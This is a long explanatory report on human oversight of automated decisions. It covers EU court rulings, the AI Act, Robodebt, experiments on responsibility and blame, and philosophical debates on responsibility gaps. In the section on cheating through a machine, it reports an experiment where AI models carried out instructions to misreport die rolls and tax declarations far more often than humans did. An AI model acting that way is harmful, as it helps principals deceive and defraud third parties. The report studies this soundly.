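It can also be hard to say which step is the decision. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes an English local authority that used software to predict which older people were at risk of falling. Call-centre staff telephoned those whose predicted risk was above a threshold and offered help. Members of the project team kept reminding each other that the person on the telephone made the decisions about care, not the software. One colleague thought that passing the list to the call centre was itself a decision. There is a strong practical reason for that view, because anyone the software wrongly left off the list would never get a call from the person who was supposed to decide.

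### SCHUFA and later changes

The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a debt. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for information about her score, and SCHUFA gave her only a general explanation. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend.

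The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the person would have no useful remedy. The bank could point to an employee who had signed the letter without knowing how the score worked, and the agency, which did know, could say it had made no decision.

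The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, which organisations must respect even if nobody invokes it. This matters for people like the Robodebt recipients who never answered their letters. But the ruling leaves open how heavily a bank must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A bank that gives real weight to other evidence may fall outside the ruling.

In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right.

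The European Commission has since proposed narrowing Article 22. Its November 2025 draft, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and member states, would rewrite the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also confirm that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would give companies more certainty, but customers would lose a useful argument, that automation was convenient but not necessary.

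### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The overseer must also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

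Under the matching duty in Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Together, the two articles address McDermid's complaint that the people who had to take over from MCAS lacked the means to do so.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

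The Act might not have covered Robodebt, even though its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's division of a year's wages by 26 is such a rule. The older GDPR has no such limit, so on this point it would have protected recipients better.

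### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Both laws assume that a human who can overrule an automated system will do so when it is wrong. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world that rely on human oversight and found little evidence that people can carry out the oversight required of them.

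People often defer to a computer's advice, and when they overrule it they are not reliably right. Green drew on laboratory experiments and on courts in the United States, where judges see a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Human review can also add a new bias instead of removing an existing one. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score.

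Green's second objection is that an oversight rule can make a flawed system look acceptable, so that an agency adopts software it would otherwise have had to justify or abandon. When harm follows, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green would require agencies to prove that a system and its oversight work before they use it.

Australia has an example of the reassurance that worries Green. Critics of automated assessments in the country's disability insurance scheme have called them "Roboplanning". Shorten rejected the comparison with Robodebt because a human remained in the loop and could change a person's plan, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Human review may be a real safeguard, but that depends on how often staff change plans and whether their changes are improvements, neither of which can be inferred from the fact that a human is involved.

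The best reply to Green comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a computer's risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied those cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

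Unlike many reviewers, these workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could form a view without the score, and they had the authority to act on it. The evidence covers only one agency and one kind of error, and staff may be much worse at noticing a bias that affects every score equally. But it comes from real decisions, and it shows that Green's pessimism does not hold everywhere.

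The officers who checked Australian benefit files before Robodebt worked under similar conditions, which cost money to provide. If a proper check took two hours (an invented figure), 20,000 cases a year would require about 20 full-time staff, and 20,000 a week would require more than 1,000. The government expected Robodebt to save money by removing this work, so a rule requiring meaningful review would have destroyed most of the financial case for the scheme. An agency under the same pressure has a strong reason to keep human reviewers but give them less time for each case.

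### A right to refuse and a right to review

People often use "the right to a human decision" for two different rights. One is the right to refuse automation and have a human make the decision in the first place. The other is the right to have a human reconsider a machine's decision on request.

Article 22 starts as a ban, which is stronger than either right because it protects people even if they do nothing. Once an exception applies, however, people usually have only a right to review. Britain has moved further towards review. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow fully automated decisions, provided people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The stricter approach remains for sensitive data. Article 14 of the AI Act gives the affected person neither right, because it places duties on companies.

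A large advantage of review is that an agency can decide simple cases quickly and spend its staff's time on disputed ones. Robodebt shows how much this depends on the people affected challenging wrong decisions. Throughout the scheme, they had a right to review by tribunal members who understood the law and could cancel a debt. But to use that right, a recipient had to receive the letter, suspect an error that the notice did not explain, and have the confidence to appeal. Most people in the pilots did not even contact the agency.

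A reviewer also needs the power to change the result. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) claims that reviewers in newer Australian assessment systems can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If so, people have a right to a second calculation more than to a human decision. The tribunal had more power, but its decisions applied only to individual cases, so the department could keep applying the rule the tribunal had rejected.

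The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better review of automated decisions, but not a right to refuse them. It called for a clear way to challenge these decisions, public access to the rules behind them, a body to audit them, and no debt recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it. It also recommended that the tribunal publish its important first-level decisions. These measures would have helped, particularly publication, because one recipient's successful appeal could then have alerted thousands of others.

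A right to refuse would have let recipients opt out of the automated decision before it created a false debt. Refusing can cause delay, which matters to someone waiting for a first payment. Human caseworkers also make mistakes, and a claimant who refuses an accurate system may get a worse decision. Refusal also shares the main weakness of review, since it helps only people who know about the right and use it.

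For debts and other decisions that take something away, a better protection is to make the agency establish the facts before it acts. The department's old procedure came closer to this, because an officer checked the file and asked the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before raising a debt. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. A duty to investigate first helps protect people who have moved house and never see the letter. Automatic approval of a benefit needs much less protection, because the claimant gets the money and has no reason to insist on a human decision.

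## Experiments on how automation changes felt responsibility and blame

A right to human review gives people little protection if the reviewer takes no responsibility for the machine's decision. Psychologists have run experiments on how people feel and behave when a machine does part of their work, and on how outsiders judge them when something goes wrong. These are separate questions, because an operator may feel no responsibility for an accident and still deserve blame for it, or feel guilty about one that nobody could have prevented.

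### The feeling of being in control

The "sense of agency" is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* links it to feelings of responsibility and regret. Some researchers think that losing this sense is one reason operators struggle to take over when automation fails.

Researchers can ask people to rate how much control they feel, but people may give the answer they think is expected. Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure based on how long a delay seems. When people deliberately do something that has an effect, such as pressing a key that sounds a tone, the delay between the key press and the tone seems shorter than the same delay after an involuntary movement. This is called "intentional binding". If the delay seems longer, researchers infer that the person feels less in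 control.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this method to a simulated autopilot. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA but were not pilots and had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each watched an aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in its path. Avoiding it took three steps, which the researchers automated one by one:

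| Level of automation | Choosing a new heading | Entering it with a wheel | Pressing the button to activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. They did this nine times at each level of automation, then rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

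With each extra automated step, participants judged the delays to be longer and their ratings fell. At all but the highest level of automation, they pressed the same button and waited for the same message, so the button itself cannot explain why they felt less in control. The levels differed in how much participants had done before pressing it. They evidently felt less in control when confirming the computer's decision than when making the decision themselves.

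The effect did not appear at the shortest delay. The highest level of automation is also hard to compare with the others, because participants pressed nothing and timed the delay from a light and a sound. The study had only 13 participants and no harm was at stake, so it is better evidence that the feeling of control comes in degrees than of how a pilot feels in an emergency. Berberian and colleagues left the question of whether people who feel more in control also perform better to later research.

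### Six options or one

A sense of control is not quite the same as feeling responsible for an accident. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured felt responsibility directly in an online experiment with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone.

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. In every video, a problem such as bad weather arose, and a sound signalled that the human had to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Depending on the participant's group, a simulated AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

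On the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People who had only one action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions. The system's developer did not get more of the blame when participants had less choice. The results for the AI are unclear. According to the paper's summary, the AI's rating did not change, but the detailed results show a difference between the groups with one action and six.

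Only the group with one action decided more accurately on the first nine flights. This was almost guaranteed, because their single action was always the right one, whereas a real system would sometimes leave the wrong one. People with two actions did no better than people with six, which is more surprising, since a random guess would have been right half the time instead of one time in six. Participants could probably rule out the worst options without help.

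An earlier experiment, described in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, found that people's sense of agency fell gradually as they had fewer options. Faas and colleagues found no such gradual decline in felt responsibility. Both results could be right, because a person choosing between two actions may feel less free than one choosing among six, but equally responsible for the result.

The same review reports that people feel less agency when they act on someone else's orders, and that those who give the orders also feel less agency than when they act themselves. If automated orders have a similar effect, everyone involved in a harmful outcome could feel that it was not really their doing.

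The participants in the drone study probably had little experience with drones, and they knew that nobody would be hurt. Professional operators, who are trained and could lose their jobs, may feel responsible even when they have only one option.

### Cheating through a machine

People who feel less responsible might also behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating. In the first of their 13 experiments, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one US cent for each reported one, two cents for each two, and so on up to six cents, so they could make money by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways:

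| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | Specified which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

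In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and they cheated at almost the same rate as people who had to use it in the first experiment. The first result is therefore unlikely to have come from dishonest people seeking out a machine as cover for cheating.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to how explicit the request has to be. Someone writing rules must tell the machine to report a two as a six, whereas someone turning a dial towards profit can cheat without stating the lie. This explanation is plausible, but they also measured participants' moral emotions and found no clear pattern. The experiments therefore show that people cheated more, but not that they did so because they felt less responsible.

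The 15% figure, and so the size of the gap between the methods, also partly reflects how the researchers classified the answers. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven. Others may have seen a middle setting as a harmless compromise. The direction of the result is still convincing, because the honest setting was as easy to choose as any other.

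In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants asked for no more cheating from the AI than from the human. However, the AI models obeyed requests for full cheating more often than the humans did. Three of the four models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%, while many of the humans reported the rolls honestly even though they would have earned more by obeying. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and these rates may not apply to newer ones.

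Another test used a tax on participants' earnings that went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted an AI to declare 83% of their income and a human to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference. The humans were again more likely than the AI models to refuse to cheat.

An organisation that replaces staff with software may therefore lose people who would have refused an improper instruction. Robodebt suggests that staff are an unreliable safeguard, because they applied the unlawful averaging rule in the scheme's manual version in 2015.

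Participants could earn at most 60 cents from the die rolls, and lying about them had no obvious victim. Participants also acted like managers or designers, telling a system what to achieve. Pilots and safety drivers supervise systems that somebody else has instructed, so these experiments provide little evidence about how carefully they supervise.

### How outsiders judge a driver who supervises

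People blaming others for an accident may apply a different standard to someone who was supervising a machine. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* (2023) reports three experiments in which a total of 1,811 participants read about a driver who could not avoid hurting someone but could choose whether to swerve.

Participants judged the drivers of ordinary cars by how much harm resulted, which philosophers call a consequentialist standard. They judged drivers who were monitoring an automated car mainly by whether the driver acted, and thought better of those who did. The paper calls this standard deontological because it concerns the act more than its result.

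A more detailed poster by the same researchers, *Does Automation Alter Moral Appraisals of (In)Action* (Schurr and Moran, 2020), describes an experiment in which 722 people judged drivers who were about to hit children. For ordinary drivers, participants preferred whichever choice hurt fewer children. For drivers of automated cars, they rated swerving as more moral even when going straight would have hurt fewer. In another experiment, with 353 people, three children were injured whatever the driver did. Participants judged ordinary drivers the same whether or not they swerved, but thought better of a supervising driver who swerved. Their views on punishment followed the same pattern.

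Schurr and Moran suggest that an automated default makes a person's decision to act stand out. A simpler explanation is that a supervising driver is there to intervene, so doing nothing looks like neglect. If juries reason in the same way, a driver who correctly leaves the automation alone could face more blame than one who grabs the wheel and makes the accident worse. But the participants read short scenarios in which every outcome was certain, whereas a court would hear what the driver knew at the time.

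### Blame without the ability to prevent a crash

Partly automated cars can hand control back to the driver with very little warning. In Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), 250 people each read one of five versions of a crash that followed such a handover. The driver had either been paying attention or had spent a short or long time daydreaming or using the entertainment system. On 100-point scales, participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to avoid the crash, then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

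Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they still held the driver mainly responsible. They rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. Distraction raised the driver's rating by about ten points, whether the driver had chosen to look at a screen or was daydreaming. The manufacturer's rating did not rise when the driver was less able to respond.

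The result supports Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because people blamed the driver even while recognising that the driver could do little. But it does not show that blaming the driver was wrong in every version. A driver who chooses to read the news has caused their own inability to respond, and deserves more blame than one whose mind wanders after a long period with nothing to do, though participants did not make that distinction.

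Two features of the study's design make the judgements harder to interpret. The question about responsibility deliberately covered legal, causal and moral responsibility together, so a participant could give a driver a high rating only because the driver had a duty to watch the road. The scenario meant to show a long daydream mentioned only "a few seconds" of inattention, which weakens the comparison between short and long distractions.

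### Conflicting results on people and machines

In three experiments reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as they gave human drivers in similar roles. According to Beckers and colleagues, the same research found that people blamed the human more when both the human and the machine failed to prevent a crash.

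*The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) cites evidence that people generally blame artificial agents less than they blame humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. This difference may come partly from what participants are comparing. If a human and a machine share control of a car, participants can blame the human for failing to supervise. If they compare a self-driving car's crash with an ordinary driver's, there is no supervisor to blame, and they may expect more of the machine.

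The recent study closest to Schurr and Moran's work is *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), which compared a human driver with an AI that made the decision itself. In one experiment with 269 people, saving more lives meant sacrificing the driver. Participants rated how far the decision-maker was a moral agent. Sacrificing the driver raised that rating for both, but much more for the human. This fits the finding that outcomes weigh more heavily when people judge an ordinary driver. It is not a replication, because nobody was monitoring the AI, and a human who gives up their own life may be admired for courage as well as for the number saved.

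*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, published in November 2026, examined shared decisions outside driving. Participants read about a legal decision that a person had made with the help of AI and that had gone wrong. The three versions of the story differed in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could intervene. Because these all varied at the same time, the experiment cannot establish which of them affected participants' judgements.

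### Moral deskilling

The experiments so far measured people over minutes. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Shannon Vallor (2013) argued that automation could cause moral deskilling over a whole career, meaning that people lose skill in moral judgement through lack of practice.

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people become honest or brave by repeatedly acting that way, at first by imitating others who already do. Acting well also takes skill, such as noticing what matters in a situation and judging how much force it justifies. If machines make those choices, soldiers lose the practice that builds the skill. Vallor argues that giving a human supervisor a veto does not solve the problem, because people must learn to make such decisions themselves before they are fit to overrule them. A supervisor who has a fraction of a second to stop an attack, or dozens of drones to watch, gets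 little chance to learn.

Vallor's argument extends Bainbridge's from manual skill to moral skill. Vallor draws comparisons with machinists and nurses, while Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, draws one with pilots. Green points out that pilots handle take-off and landing themselves so that they keep the skills they would need if the autopilot failed. He thinks people likewise need to keep practising the hardest moral decisions.

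The comparison gives the hypothesis some support. Casner and colleagues found that pilots kept their hand-eye skills better than some of their mental skills, and moral judgement is more like a mental skill than a hand-eye one. But people can practise flying only in an aircraft or simulator, whereas they make moral choices every day, at home and at work.

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) makes a related objection using one of Vallor's examples. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between fleeing Vietnamese villagers and the soldiers killing them. Hovd argues that Thompson's upbringing, his church and the Boy Scouts could have prepared him for that moment as well as his military experience. Hovd adds that if only experience of war could teach people to judge it, civilian control of an army would be hard to justify.

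Vallor's argument is more convincing when a decision needs specialised knowledge. People need only ordinary decency to recognise a massacre, but a soldier judging whether an attack is proportionate, or a caseworker judging whether a tax record is misleading, also needs knowledge gained partly by doing the work.

Hovd thinks the greater danger is that an institution will lose its ethical knowledge or its ability to act on it. Robodebt fits this account better than Vallor's. Colleen Taylor, the front-line worker who took her concerns to the head of the department, could still see that something was wrong, but the department had removed the checks through which her judgement might have led to a correction.

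Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question, but researchers have barely tested moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual and narrative reviews on the subject. The one quasi-experiment it describes found a modest effect in a classroom, where conditions are very different from those in a pilot's or soldier's career. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports better moral reasoning among participants in three pilot studies of structured ethical discussion. This suggests that practice may help people who oversee AI, but not that automation had weakened their judgement.

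Even the evidence on technical skill is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a 2025 study of 19 doctors who performed colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the rate at which the doctors found advanced growths did not fall significantly.

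Moral deskilling is harder to measure than a detection rate, which researchers can count. To test for it, they would need a convincing measure of good judgement, and would have to spend years comparing people who work with automation to similar people who make the same decisions themselves. The cheating experiments do not test for deskilling, because participants became less honest as soon as they had a machine to instruct, too quickly to have lost a skill.

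### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Responsibility usually depends on control, knowledge and freedom to act, but people can feel responsible for outcomes they could not control. On the tenth flight in the drone experiment, no available action would have saved the drone, so people with six actions were no better able to prevent the crash than people with one. Those with six still felt more responsible, because they had made a choice. This was a reasonable mistake, since they did not know that every action would fail. An employer could therefore make operators feel responsible by giving them several useless options.

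People can also feel too little responsibility. A safety driver who has come to feel like a passenger is still partly responsible for a crash if they agreed to watch the road and could have braked in time. A manager who sets a profit target and leaves the method to software may feel innocent of the fraud that follows, but that feeling does not excuse them if they could have foreseen it.

Operators' feelings are still useful evidence about their position. When they report that a decision was not really theirs, they may be right, and an investigator should check what they knew and what they could have changed. The drone operators who were given only one action were largely right, because they could only accept or refuse it. If a real system left its operator with one option and that option was wrong, much of the responsibility would lie with the people who designed the system to remove the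 others.

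## Rival ways to divide responsibility between people and machines

Philosophers disagree about who is responsible for a harm even when the facts are clear, and an invented case helps to show why.

The pilot of a light aircraft carrying three passengers collapses. An emergency landing system, like the one some small aircraft already have, takes control. Two runways are within reach. The nearer one is at a quiet airfield with no controllers. The other is 15 minutes further away, and controllers there could clear it before the aircraft arrived. The system's rules favour the nearest suitable runway, because a pilot who collapses may need a hospital quickly. The system broadcasts a warning and lands at the quiet airfield. A worker mending a runway light has no radio, and the system cannot detect people. The aircraft kills the worker, and everyone on board survives.

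Nobody broke a rule. The manufacturer tested the system thoroughly, the regulator approved it, the owner maintained it, and the airfield let people work without a radio when no flights were due.

The worker's family may want someone to blame, an explanation, money, or a change that prevents another death. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report that treats the lack of each as a separate responsibility gap. An insurer could therefore pay the family in full and still leave them with nobody to blame and no explanation.

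### Matthias and the machine that learns

The debate began in 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. He started from ordinary practice, in which someone who uses a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, because they know from the manual what the machine will do and so have control over it. For example, if a house burns down while its owner is using a candle normally, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

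This arrangement fails when a machine's behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias's example is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted that. It also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trying things that may not work.

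How this applies to the landing depends on how engineers built the system. If they wrote the rule about the nearest runway by hand, Matthias sees no gap, because they can read and correct the rule, and any error in it is theirs. If the system works as specified, whoever operates the aircraft is responsible.

Suppose instead that the system keeps learning in service. Over hundreds of practice approaches, it comes to favour quiet airfields because other traffic seldom interrupts a landing there. No engineer wrote that preference, and none could find it by reading the numbers that store what the system has learned. Matthias would say it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for the worker's death. His argument is weaker if engineers train the system in advance and then leave it unchanged, because they can test it for as long as they like before it flies, even though they still cannot read its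 rules.

The main objection is that somebody chose to put a constantly changing system into an aircraft. They could foresee that it would sometimes make dangerous mistakes, even though they could not foresee this landing. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such a machine without proper warnings. Otherwise, he argues, knowing how often a machine goes wrong does not give anyone control over a particular error. He also thinks society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

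His point about control requires more foresight than people normally need to be responsible. A haulage company that skips brake inspections cannot predict which lorry will crash, but it is to blame when one does. Blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable. The claim that society needs learning machines is more persuasive for some tasks than others. Choosing a runway, for example, does not obviously require software that keeps learning in service.

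### The view that there is no gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls philosophers who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed "fatalists", and those who think it is not a real problem "deflationists". AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* makes the deflationist case using the example of lifts. A century ago, human operators opened the doors and worked the lever. When lifts became automatic, nobody claimed that this created a responsibility gap. Responsibility for accidents moved to the manufacturer if the design was faulty, to the building's owner if maintenance was poor, or to a passenger who misused the lift.

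The same approach can apply to the landing. The manufacturer is responsible if it should have included a way to detect people, and the airfield is responsible if its radio rule was unsafe. The aircraft's owner would be responsible if the system had failed because of poor maintenance.

The comparison works best for machines with fixed rules. Unlike Matthias's lift, an early automatic lift did the same thing every time someone pressed a button. But people are already responsible for others whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. According to Danaher, the philosopher Sven Nyholm compares supervising a machine to supervising other people, and other writers use the example of trained animals. A dog's owner is responsible for how they keep the dog, even though they cannot predict every bite.

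Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that there is a responsibility gap even when no human is responsible. As Danaher explains Tigard's view, nothing is missing if neither the machine nor any person is a suitable target for blame. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports a similar doubt about the debate's usual examples, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons: the harm they cause may just be accidental.

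It seems wrong to treat the worker's death like a lightning strike, since people designed, approved and sold the system that caused it. Tigard can reply that if those people did something wrong, they are responsible, so there is still no responsibility gap. This reply is consistent, but it leaves the family to find out which of them did wrong.

This difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of "many hands", also arose with the Therac-25. In the landing case, the engineers left out a detector because airfields are supposed to keep people off runways. The airfield allowed work without a radio because no flights were due. The regulator accepted both arrangements because emergency landings are rare. Each decision looks reasonable by itself but relied on someone else's precaution.

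AI Futures distinguishes this problem from a true gap. When a court convicts an innocent person, it may be hard to tell whether the police, the prosecutor or the judge was at fault, but somebody may well have been. The distinction is sound, but it does not help if everyone involved in the landing acted reasonably. That possibility is not unique to machines, and Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that philosophers also discuss gaps involving governments and companies.

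Deflationists also argue, on practical grounds, that talk of a gap gives people an excuse. AI Futures cites MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. The system falsely accused up to 40,000 people, and politicians and officials avoided responsibility by blaming the software. This case is a good reason to be suspicious when an organisation says nobody could have known, but it does not prove that every such claim is false.

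### Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps

John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, thinks some responsibility gaps are real and worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, so any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice.

Danaher borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why the unmet obligation matters. Someone who believes they married on a Friday will drop that belief when they learn the date was a Saturday, but someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may still regret missing New York. Moral conflicts are like the second case, so a doctor can make a defensible choice and still feel that they failed the other patient.

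People cope with tragic choices by pretending that they are not tragic, by passing them to somebody else, or by accepting responsibility. Each strategy has a drawback. Pretending means ignoring the truth. Accepting responsibility can expose a person to unfair blame, and Danaher cites Elish's moral crumple zones as an example. Passing the choice to another person can also transfer the distress, as happened to the moderators who review traumatic material for Facebook. A machine feels no distress, so giving it the choice removes the distress instead of transferring it. People get this benefit only if they accept that nobody is responsible for what the machine chooses.

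In the landing case, the conflict is between getting the pilot to a hospital quickly and using a runway that controllers can clear. A dispatcher on the ground who chose the nearer runway might have felt guilty about the worker for years, and might have felt just as bad if they had chosen the other and the pilot had died on the way. Letting the landing system choose spares the dispatcher that guilt in either case. Danaher would allow this only if the choice really was tragic, the system was reliable, and people had openly discussed beforehand whether to delegate the decision.

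The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a task are still responsible for it. In a variation on his examples, hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments. They would have been responsible for the result if they had divided it themselves, so it is hard to see why using a machine should excuse them.

Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the result is bad. Two farmers who disagree about a shared field may be right to ask an arbitrator to divide it, and they are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. He adds that people should not face blame for truly tragic choices, so the managers had little responsibility to begin with.

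This is a good defence of people who made a hard choice carefully, but it is less clear that the machine helped them. An engineer who writes a rule to use the nearest runway has already made the tragic choice, perhaps years before the rule is used. Danaher concedes that putting such a trade-off into software can make it harder to ignore. He answers that engineers can build a system that does not reveal how it weighs the competing values, and that this may sometimes be better. In aviation, hiding the weighting would be a serious drawback even if it gave people peace of mind, because a regulator could not check how much weight the system gave to people on the ground.

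Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, argues that admitting a responsibility gap already means admitting a problem. Danaher could accept that something is lost and still hold that the relief is worth more than the loss. But the worker's family, who get none of the relief, would weigh the two differently. Danaher suggests that a social insurance fund could compensate people in their position.

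Danaher's argument also covers only part of the case. The missing radio involved no tragic choice, because the airfield could have supplied one cheaply without sacrificing anyone. A company might still describe the whole accident as the result of an impossible choice. Danaher recognises this danger, which other writers call "agency laundering", and relies on the earlier public discussion to prevent it.

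### Owing an answer without being at fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that harm caused by AI usually leaves too many people responsible, not too few. In *AI and Responsibility*, he defines "strict moral answerability", a kind of responsibility that does not depend on fault. A person has it if they caused or contributed to a harm and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

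His main example is another case from Williams. A lorry driver who has done nothing wrong runs over and kills a child. Nobody should blame him, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive on. The parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer. He might say that he was driving carefully but could not stop in time, and acknowledge his part in the death. He does not have to accept punishment or, on this ground alone, pay compensation.

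Kiener explains why the obligation survives using an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone has a reason to do something but cannot do it, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow. Since the driver can no longer protect the child, the next best thing is to show the family that he took the child's safety seriously.

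After the landing, the engineers, the testers, the regulator's staff, the aircraft's owner and the airfield manager would all owe the worker's family an answer, because they all contributed to the death and had a duty to guard against it. The pilot probably owes one too, although their answer may only be that they had passed a medical examination and felt well. With this kind of responsibility, adding another person does not reduce anyone else's share. But a company that supplied a backup landing system would owe no answer if the backup never switched on, because Kiener requires an actual contribution to the harm.

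David Shoemaker, who has a rival theory of answerability, objects that people can answer only for what reflects their own judgement, so they cannot answer for a harm they could not have foreseen, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) repeat Kiener's reply that there was an earlier opportunity. The lorry driver had no chance of seeing the child, but he could check his brakes and keep to a safe speed. Similarly, the engineers could consider what would happen if someone was on the runway, even though they could not know about this worker.

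The reply is convincing in the engineers' case, because a person on a runway is an obvious hazard. It is harder to apply to a kind of accident nobody had imagined, since nobody can take specific precautions against it.

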